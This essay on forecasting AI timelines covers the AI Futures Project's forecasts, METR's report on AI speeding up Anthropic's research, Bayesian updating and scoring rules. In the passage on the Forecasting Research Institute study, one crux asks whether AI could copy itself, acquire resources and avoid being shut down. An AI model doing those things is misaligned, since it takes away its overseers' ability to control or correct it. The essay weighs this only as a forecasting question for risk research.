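Lifland and Kokotajlo also differ in how they adjust the model's output. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both moved the model's median for the AC later, Lifland by about a year and a half and Kokotajlo by about a year. By August, Kokotajlo was moving it a month earlier, while Lifland still wanted a later date.

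Halstead's disagreement with Kokotajlo is easier to break down. Kokotajlo gave the AC a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, so his figure for January 2030 must have been slightly lower. Halstead's was 60%, a gap of nearly 30 percentage points. Halstead cut the model's 70% to 60%, which accounts for 10 of those points. Most of the rest must come from the parameters, since Kokotajlo adjusted his own model output very little.

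According to the AI Futures Project, Halstead had reasons to move the date both earlier and later. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, which made human-level coding seem closer too. Halstead also expected AI companies to spend more than the model assumed. But AI's unreliable judgment and imperfect alignment might become the main obstacle to using it, which would slow the growth of coding uplift. Kokotajlo made his one-month adjustment because real progress seemed to be about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the AC in mid-2027.

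The three also disagree about what happens after the AC. One parameter sets how fast AI's research taste improves as computing power and algorithms improve. Kokotajlo set it at 3, Halstead at 2.69 and Lifland at 2.3, up from 2.1 before the P-Zero results. A higher value brings forward the SAR and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) but has little effect on the date of the AC, so it explains little of the gap between their AC dates.

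Forecasters with a shared model could publish the explanation themselves by changing one input at a time. Suppose an imaginary colleague of Kokotajlo's thinks that present uplift is 1.5x instead of 2x, that it doubles (after subtracting 1) every 7 months instead of 5, and that an AC needs 32x instead of 20x. The simple uplift model then gives a date about 20 months later than Kokotajlo's:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Delay |
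|---|---|
| Doubling time of 7 months | 8.5 months |
| Present uplift of 1.5x | 5 months |
| Uplift of 32x at AC | 3.5 months |
| Extra delay from making all three changes together | 3.4 months |

The extra delay arises because the colleague needs more doublings and each one takes longer. The two should clearly discuss the doubling time first.

In November, METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research brought the group's forecasts closer together. Lifland's median for the SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, and Kokotajlo's moved from around the end of 2028 to 2027. But the group still gave a range of 35–65% for the probability of TED-AI arriving before 2028. METR's estimate concerned the present pace of research, while the date of TED-AI also depends on how fast AI improves once it can do the research alone, which nobody has yet observed.

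### Disagreements about definitions, facts, models and values

Forecasters who want to narrow a disagreement need to know what kind it is. Sarma and colleagues find that different definitions of artificial general intelligence explain some of the disagreement about its date, but that much would remain if everyone used the same definition. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Members of the AI Futures Project, for example, disagreed by years while using the same definition, the same condition and much the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials need to know whether experts differ about facts, theoretical models or values, and that this matters more than getting the experts to agree.

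Differences in definition are the easiest to check. If two people's dates move closer together when they forecast the same written test, they were disagreeing about definitions. Greenblatt, for example, uses a stricter version of TED-AI than the AI Futures Project's detailed test, so his date should be later even if he agrees with the group about everything else.

A disagreement is about facts if a measurement that both people would accept could settle it, as with a disagreement about present coding uplift. But some facts are private. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that private information pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates. Readers couldn't examine the information, but he could have told them how many months earlier it had moved his forecast.

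Forecasters can disagree about models even when they accept the same measurement. One forecaster thinks that each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last, while another expects a steady rate. Naam's critique of time horizons combines a dispute about facts with one about models. Someone could accept his figures for how well AI does real work today and still expect its performance on that work to improve as fast as its benchmark results.

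Values should affect what people do about a forecast and not the forecast itself, but they can influence the forecast anyway. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he felt he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant a somewhat later date. That is cautious for a forecaster who worries about raising a false alarm, but someone in charge of a lab's security would probably call an earlier date cautious. Forecasters who make such an adjustment should report it separately so that readers with other priorities can remove it.

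Asking people directly is a good way to find out which kind of disagreement they have. A written dialogue in November 2023 that included habryka and Kokotajlo began with charts of three forecasters' distributions for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs and for a thousandfold rise in energy use. The moderator then asked each forecaster which of their own beliefs the other two would most dispute. To answer, a forecaster has to understand the others' reasoning, and Kokotajlo said he didn't yet understand one colleague's views well enough.

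### An attempt to make two camps agree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far structured discussion can narrow a disagreement about AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The 22 participants included a "concerned" group of experts and a "sceptical" group made up mainly of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They spent weeks reading, discussing and forecasting, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds.

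The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Averaging the two final medians would give about 10% using the arithmetic mean and under 2% using the geometric mean of odds. Neither figure would represent what either group believed, so here the separate medians are much more useful than any average.

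The concerned group and the sceptics seem to have disagreed most about how quickly powerful AI could lead to disaster and how well people would respond, which are partly questions about what people and AI systems will choose to do. They disagreed less about capability, since both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Their forecasts were also much closer when the question covered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

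One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or about one percentage point out of 20. This means that neither group expected the next few years to settle the argument. A particular result might still bring the groups together, because the expected change can be small when the most surprising answer is unlikely.

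The study was small, and the organisers chose participants who already disagreed strongly, so it can't show how far a typical pair of forecasters would converge. In 2025 the institute published a related test, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which graded short-term forecasts from a larger tournament it ran in 2022. It found no relationship between people's accuracy on those questions and how much long-term risk they saw, so the early scores offered very little help in choosing between the two camps.

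## Revising a forecast after new evidence

A dated forecast has to change as time passes, even if nobody learns anything new about the technology. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in each of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and a 40% chance of arriving later. The median arrival date is the middle of 2029. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the forecaster has to divide each remaining probability by 0.8 so that they add up to 100%. The chances for 2028 and 2029 rise to 25% each, and the median moves to the end of 2029, even though the forecaster's view of how AI is progressing hasn't changed.

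The general formula is:

new chance by a date = (old chance by that date − old chance by now) ÷ (1 − old chance by now)

The new median is the date at which the old curve reached the point halfway between the probability it assigned to dates that have now passed and 100%. Here that probability is 20%, so the point is 60%. If 2028 also passes without the milestone, the point rises to 70%, and this forecast doesn't give a date for it because it groups everything after 2029 as "later". Readers can't make this correction if a forecaster doesn't publish the late part of the curve.

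In the example, the median moved half a year later while a full year passed, so the expected wait got shorter, though headline writers would probably call the change a delay. It is also a mistake to treat an unchanged date as an unchanged opinion. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its members' forecasts, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025. Two years without AGI should have pushed the date somewhat later, so by keeping it at 2027 he was in effect raising his estimate of how fast AI was improving.

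### Bayes' rule and filtering

For new evidence, Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

Suppose a forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, which is odds of 1 to 4. An evaluator then finds that AI is speeding up a company's progress by a factor of at least 1.7. The forecaster had thought there was a 12% chance of such a large speed-up by now if an SAR was coming by the end of 2027, and a 2% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 6, the new odds are 6 to 4, and the probability rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the situation that real forecasters faced in November 2026.

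The evaluator could also be wrong. Suppose it had a 4% chance of reporting a speed-up this large when there was none. The forecaster would then see such a report about 15.5% of the time if an SAR was coming and 5.9% of the time if it wasn't, so the likelihood ratio falls to 2.6 and the new probability is only about 40%. The 4% error rate matters this much because the forecaster had given a real speed-up of this size only a 4% chance, so a mistaken report was about as likely as a true one. Surprising evidence therefore has to come from a more reliable source than expected evidence does.

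Forecasters who use a simulation can do the same calculation by filtering, which means keeping only the simulated futures that match what has happened. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 simulated futures have an SAR by the end of 2027, and the large speed-up occurs in 240 of those and in 160 of the other 8,000. Filtering leaves the 400 futures with the speed-up. The SAR arrives by the end of 2027 in 240 of them, or 60%, the same answer as before. To allow for the evaluator's mistakes, the forecaster also keeps the futures that don't match but gives each a small weight, here 4%, which brings the answer back to about 40%.

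Filtering updates everything in the model at once, so the surviving futures show what the evidence implies about later milestones and which inputs now look wrong. But it can only select from futures the model can produce. If the model left out something important, none of the surviving futures will include it.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence more than once. A record benchmark score, a jump in revenue and excited staff may all result from the release of one strong model. If so, treating them as independent and multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the evidence.

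### The AI Futures Project's revisions up to August 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland have unusually long public records. These are their medians for AGI, by which the group means Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
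| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's largest revision came before the table begins. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, each inferred from a single probability, and by November 2020 it was 2030. OpenAI released GPT-3 during those months, but the group's history doesn't include a reason for the change. The 2030 figure was for the "point of no return", so part of the 20-year drop may come from switching milestones. His median fell again, to 2027, around the time he joined OpenAI in late 2022.

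Lifland moved to earlier dates more slowly. In 2021 Lifland gave early dates less weight, reasoning that people who go into AI safety tend to be those who already expect AI soon. AI then did far better on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks than Lifland or the forecasting crowd had predicted, and Lifland moved the median forecast to 2050. Lifland moved it earlier again after GPT-4, after spending time among people with earlier dates, and after the first versions of the model behind *AI 2027*.

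Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025. In February Kokotajlo was convinced by an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing about how long AI will take to get from high benchmark scores to real research work. He suspected that he found it convincing partly because returns from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, had seemed to be slowing. In August he reported a median of about the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and in November he said that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 in July because of corrections to the group's model and "downlift", evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down, and then to 2035 because of early results from the next model.

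Much of this had little to do with news about AI. The benchmark argument, the corrections and the new model all changed how the forecasters reasoned from facts they mostly already had, so a later date is not necessarily a sign that AI is slowing down. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* addressed the press's confusion of modes and medians, but a newspaper that had compared the right medians could still have wrongly inferred a slowdown.

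The group's December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a significant reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

The April 2026 revision went the other way. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project listed the causes, including METR's revised benchmark, results from new models, a shorter doubling time for time horizons and Kokotajlo's lower threshold for an AC. It didn't say how many months each was worth. A steady exponential trend gives a rough idea. Suppose that the best model could do one-hour tasks with 80% reliability in early 2026, and change Kokotajlo's two main inputs one at a time:

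| Doubling time | Horizon an AC needs | Wait | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 years | 69 months | |
| 4 months | 3 years | 50 months | 19 months sooner |
| 5.5 months | 1 year | 60 months | 9 months sooner |
| 4 months | 1 year | 44 months | 25 months sooner |

The waits are longer than Kokotajlo's own because his model allowed the trend to speed up, but the proportions are useful. The doubling time accounts for around 70% of the change and the threshold for around 30%. If the trend speeds up, the last few doublings take less time, so the threshold matters even less. Lifland's median for an AC also moved more than a year and a half earlier, and the group mentions no change to Lifland's threshold, which also suggests that the threshold matters less than the doubling time.

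Claude Opus 4.6 affected both inputs. Its measured horizon supported the faster trend, and Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because he found the model so impressive. Lowering it was reasonable if the model was better at real work than its horizon suggested, but if he was impressed by the same abilities that METR had measured, he counted them twice.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described their dates as only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an AC moved about eight months earlier, a smaller change than the previous ones. His expected wait fell from about 27 months to 15. Four months of that drop were time that had passed, and the rest came from the revision. "Slightly" understates a change that leaves people about eight fewer months to prepare. Some of the revision may also have come from the new condition on the group's dates.

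### METR's report and the November revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the evidence that changed the forecasts most. Anthropic gave METR access from August 12 to October 29. METR's researchers saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys, and counts of code written. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

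The two questions were whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. The main published evidence used for the first was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, about 2x with a range of 1.3x to 3x, covers only well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

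METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about recursive self-improvement (RSI), Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The timing fits, since the index began to climb faster around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

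In their November update, Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get that figure is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8, which gives 1.74.

Speeding up a whole company's progress by 1.7x takes far more than a 1.7x speed-up of its employees' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more it would take to double progress. Better AI comes from more training compute and from better algorithms, and the growth of compute hadn't sped up. For overall progress to double, algorithms would therefore have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for doubts about METR's figures. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the researchers'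 work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. A faster company also uses up the easy ideas sooner and needs still more work to keep up the pace, so Cotra's final estimate is about 10x.

That estimate is very uncertain, but it shows how surprising the report was. Kokotajlo's August inputs for coding uplift imply about 2.5x by November. Cotra's figure is four times as high and covers all research work, and AI speeds up most of that work less than it speeds up coding.

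The speed-up METR reported was also unlikely under the group's model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the earliest dates, the model had given a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. The December 2025 model had produced late dates largely because it projected little speed-up before coding was automated, and METR had now reported a large one.

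When Lifland and colleagues kept only the model's histories that reached a 1.7x speed-up by November, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026. Most histories that reached 1.7x by November had been below 1.2x in May, so their speed-ups were growing faster than the evidence suggested.

A forecaster shouldn't simply adopt the February date. Fewer than one in 25 histories passed the filter, and they passed because of their unusual inputs. In the median surviving history, for example, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. That may be accurate, but the model could also have missed a cause of the speed-up that will soon run out. The group looked for explanations of its error and reached no firm conclusion. Its members themselves forecast an SAR at some point in 2027, which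 is consistent with the filtered date being several months too early.

### Updating on evidence nobody else can see

Anthropic's redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that describing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

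Outsiders therefore have to update mostly on METR's judgment. As in the invented example, they need to estimate how likely METR was to reach this conclusion if the conclusion was false. There are good reasons to think this was unlikely. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected substantial acceleration. It had also criticized Anthropic's evidence before. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little information about the level of risk, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

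NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. It is least sure whether anything will soon stop progress from speeding up further, which is the question that matters most for setting a forecast's date. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

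Rodriguez describes a different reading of the published scores, by Toby Ord. Anthropic's 2026 model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of this smaller acceleration, it sped up progress by about 1.3x. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026, so on Ord's reading the result was hardly a surprise.

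Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the scores were just the part Anthropic let it publish. METR also redid the analysis with other statistical methods, with other benchmarks and with some models left out, and nearly always got a figure close to two. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to find fault with the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

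According to Infobae, METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models than with its own earlier models, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.

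A large update was right. Ord's objection applies well to the published evidence, but METR also saw the unpublished evidence, which made it more confident in its figure. A forecaster who had given a speed-up like this less than a 4% chance should still allow some probability that it is much smaller. The November forecasts do so by giving TED-AI before 2028 a probability of only 35–65%.

### Whether the forecasters moved too late or too far

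Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the November update but thought much of it should have come months earlier. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated in its document on Opus 5.5 that its progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and the document for Haiku 5.5 gave a figure of about 1.7. Staff at both companies had been saying that automated research was close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he asks what people had expected METR to find.

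The evidence had existed inside Anthropic for even longer. In its August risk report, the company wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

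Outsiders could not see any of that, and the evidence they had was ambiguous. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. Total growth would have sped up even with Anthropic growing at a steady rate of about tenfold a year, as it had been, because Anthropic made up a growing share of the total. Mowshowitz himself grants that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump at Mythos and no change of trend.

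He is right about September, though. A company's estimate of 1.5x is weaker evidence than one from METR, but it is still evidence. A forecaster whose model made large speed-ups very unlikely should have revised the forecast part of the way then, which would have made the November revision smaller. The April update had mentioned company researchers' predictions and given them little weight. That was defensible for predictions, but a measured trend in benchmark scores should have received more weight.

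In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that the forecasts overestimate AI capability. He uses data from inside AI companies to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on benchmark trends are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

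Naam's figures and METR's mostly measure different things. METR learned that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting people. A researcher who hands over hundreds of 15-minute jobs a week can get much more done, so AI can speed up research a lot even if it can only do short tasks alone. That limit matters much more for the date of an SAR, which has to do the research without human help. If AI improves as fast on real work as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would take about five doublings to close, or a year and a half at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Naam thinks progress on real work is slower than that.

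His data should make a forecaster doubt the February 2027 date and put more probability on 2028 and later. The data give much less reason to reject METR's estimate of the present speed-up. Imas and Garicano's finding bears more directly on that estimate, but METR had internal data on computing power and headcount and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

### Testing whether someone updates well

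A reader who can't judge each revision can look for patterns across many, and the simplest is repeated movement in one direction. A forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. If their chance of an AC by 2030 rises quarter after quarter, and everyone expected it to, their earlier estimates were probably too low.

This applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as TED-AI by the end of 2027, but not to a median date. A median date moves later as time passes without the milestone, as in the example where it moved from mid-2029 to the end of 2029.

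A second test concerns the size of the changes. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates correctly, from a first probability p₀ to a last one pₙ:

E[(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[pₙ(1 − pₙ)]

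The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected reduction in uncertainty. They are equal because correct changes average zero whatever came before, so the products of different changes cancel on average when the squares are added up.

If someone starts at 50% and updates their forecast until the question resolves, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. A forecaster who swings between 40% and 60% every quarter adds 0.04 each time and reaches about 0.25 after six swings while remaining as unsure as before, which suggests they are overreacting to news. Someone who moves from 50% to near certainty in many tiny steps ends up with too small a total, and probably reacted too slowly.

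Kokotajlo's published figures allow a rough test on the forecast that TED-AI will exist by the end of 2027. In January 2025, his median year was 2027, so he must have given it about 50%. In early 2026 he gave 10% by some point in 2027 and 28% by January 2029, which suggests about 15% by the end of 2027. For November 2026, the test uses 50%, the middle of the group's range. His probability fell by 35 percentage points and then rose by 35, so the squared movement is 0.1225 + 0.1225, or 0.245. His uncertainty, p(1 − p), is back at its starting value of 0.25.

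A forecaster at 50% should expect another 0.25 of movement by the end of 2027, which would bring the total to about 0.5, twice what the formula predicts. That total isn't remarkable, though it looks like overreaction, first to a slow 2025 and then to a fast 2026. Even a perfect forecaster who updates in many small steps will have totals that vary around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Two of the three probabilities are also partly guesses, and the November figure assumes no deliberate slowdown, which the earlier ones may not have. In addition, the series attracts attention because it reversed.

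Lifland's record suggests the opposite fault, revising too slowly. The history gives six medians from 2021 to April 2025: 2060, 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. All five changes were towards earlier dates, even though the passage of time pushes medians later. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction one time in 16. That is suggestive, but AI progress surprised nearly everyone in those years, and a forecaster who was unlucky rather than slow would have the same record. Adding other forecasters' records wouldn't help much, because they all revised in response to the same few events. Since April 2025, Lifland has moved the median later twice and earlier several times.

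A group needs many questions that resolve separately to use these tests properly. In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues analysed a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended either to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

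Making smaller changes would not necessarily improve a forecaster's accuracy. The tournament forecasters who made small changes did better because their first estimates were good and needed little correction. Those who updated often also tended to read more of the news. AI forecasters also get some of their evidence all at once, as with METR's report, and someone who moved only a few points after reading it would have been stubborn. The tournament finding does support Mowshowitz's complaint, because small pieces of evidence were available in September and the group waited until it had a large one.

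### What a revision notice should contain

A revised forecast is much more useful if readers can see how much of the change came from new evidence. For Lifland's November forecast, a notice could have read as follows. The final item is invented:

- Lifland's median for an SAR has moved from about 2030 to 2027.
- The passage of time since August, on its own, would have moved the date slightly later.
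- The August dates assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible. The new ones assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may account for a small part of the change.
- Most of the change comes from METR's report. The most aggressive version of the group's model had given a speed-up of this size less than a 4% chance.
- The group doesn't yet know why its model was wrong, and the public can't check most of METR's evidence.
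- If an outside evaluator finds in May 2027 that AI is still speeding up Anthropic's progress by less than 2x, the median will move back to 2028 or later.

The November update published most of this information, including the awkward figure of 4%, and the group warned that it had worked fast and might have made modelling errors. Few forecasters are as open when a model fails. Such notices most often omit the last item, the evidence that would reverse the change. Naming that evidence in advance makes it harder for the forecaster to explain it away later.

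Forecasters also have to decide when to revise. The AI Futures Project tentatively planned quarterly updates. A fixed schedule keeps forecasters from updating only when the news is dramatic, and it gives others a regular series to test. But the second-quarter update slipped to mid-August because the group was busy with other publications. A forecast can also become badly out of date between scheduled updates. The group published new dates five days after METR's report instead of waiting for its next scheduled update.

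A forecaster can announce in advance what evidence will trigger a revision. For example, they might commit to publishing a new forecast within two weeks if an evaluator reports that AI is speeding up a leading company's progress by 1.5x or more. This matters because a forecaster who chooses triggers as events occur can always find a reason to revise in the direction they prefer.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how triggers can go wrong. According to Cotra, to meet the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration", the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's measurement was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so small choices in the analysis could decide whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in August that it hadn't, but Rodriguez reports that by November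 it had told investors that it had. A forecaster who sets a trigger should therefore name who takes the measurement and use the central estimate. Crossing the trigger should only require a fresh look at the evidence, so that a false alarm takes just a few days' work.

The triggers for revising a forecast are usually events, so a year in which AI agents fail to improve triggers no revision. A forecaster who revised only after striking results would repeatedly move the forecast date earlier and never later. The best arrangement is a short update every quarter, even if it only corrects for elapsed time, with two or three triggers for unscheduled revisions. At least one trigger should be something not happening by a stated date.

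## Grading forecasts before the final date arrives

In 2026, nobody can score a forecast for 2030, but people who rely on forecasts have to decide now whom to trust. They can score the part of a forecast that covers dates already past, or check the forecaster's predictions about nearer events. Either way, they need a rule that turns a probability and an outcome into a score.

### Why an honest probability scores best

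For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. This is what they should expect from the Brier score and from a simpler rule that doesn't square the difference:

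| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected unsquared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The simpler rule looks reasonable but rewards the forecaster for rounding 70% up to certainty. The Brier score punishes exaggeration and timidity alike. If the forecaster believes p and states q, the expected score is:

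p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome 2.3%, and experts in the field had given it 8.6%. Their Brier scores are similar, at 0.95 and 0.84, while their log scores are 3.8 and 2.5. The log score is better when small probabilities matter, as they do for most dangerous capabilities, but a single forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens.

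### Scoring a date that has not arrived

To score a timeline forecast, a grader can apply the Brier score at each date and add up the results. This is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − A(t))² dt

Here F(t) is the forecast probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, and A(t) is 0 before the real arrival and 1 afterwards. With one check a year, the integral becomes a sum. Here are two invented forecasts:

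| Arrival by the end of | Early forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 10% |
| 2028 | 70% | 25% |
| 2029 | 80% | 40% |
| 2030 | 85% | 50% |

If the milestone arrives during 2028, the four squared differences add up to 0.40 for the early forecaster and 1.18 for the late one. If it arrives during 2029, the totals are 0.80 and 0.68.

Now suppose it is the end of 2028 and the milestone hasn't arrived. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and medical researchers face it whenever a study ends before every patient has relapsed. The grader can add up only the checks for 2027 and 2028, which gives 0.74 and 0.07. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) shows that a CRPS cut off this way is still proper for the part of the curve before the cut-off. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) offers a general method in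 which the grader converts the forecast into a forecast of what they will be able to observe, then scores that. For a fixed cut-off, this means merging all later dates into a single outcome, "not yet".

The cut-off has to apply even if the milestone arrives early. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a score that stops at the cut-off only if the milestone hasn't arrived by then, and described it as proper, which the 2026 work on fixed horizons disputes. Under that score, putting probability on distant dates lowers the forecaster's score if the milestone arrives early and gains nothing if it doesn't. A forecaster could therefore improve their expected score by pretending to be certain that the milestone would arrive just after the cut-off.

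Even a proper score measures very little before the milestone arrives. Until then, whoever gave the latest dates scores best, and someone who said "never" has a perfect score. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Halstead gave the Automated Coder (AC) a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it less. If it hasn't arrived by then, all three will score 0.01 or less. Their forecasts for 2030 differ widely, but the January 2027 score can't show whose is better.

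### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

A detailed scenario contains many predictions that can be checked early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. For each one they estimated a pace, where 1x means reality was on schedule and 0.5x means it was moving half as fast. If reality is roughly following the scenario, they adjust the remaining dates to match the overall pace.

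A February estimate put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the window to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging within categories first, so that computing power counted as only one category, gave 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Without allowing for slower growth, a pace of 84% would move the start of the 2027 events from December 2027 to May 2027.

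Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the categories because they are less sure what a given amount of computing power will achieve than how much of it companies will have. The record of Cotra's earlier model of AI timelines supports their choice. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the model was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but it assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the real figure was about 200%. A grade based mostly on computing power would have made the model look excellent.

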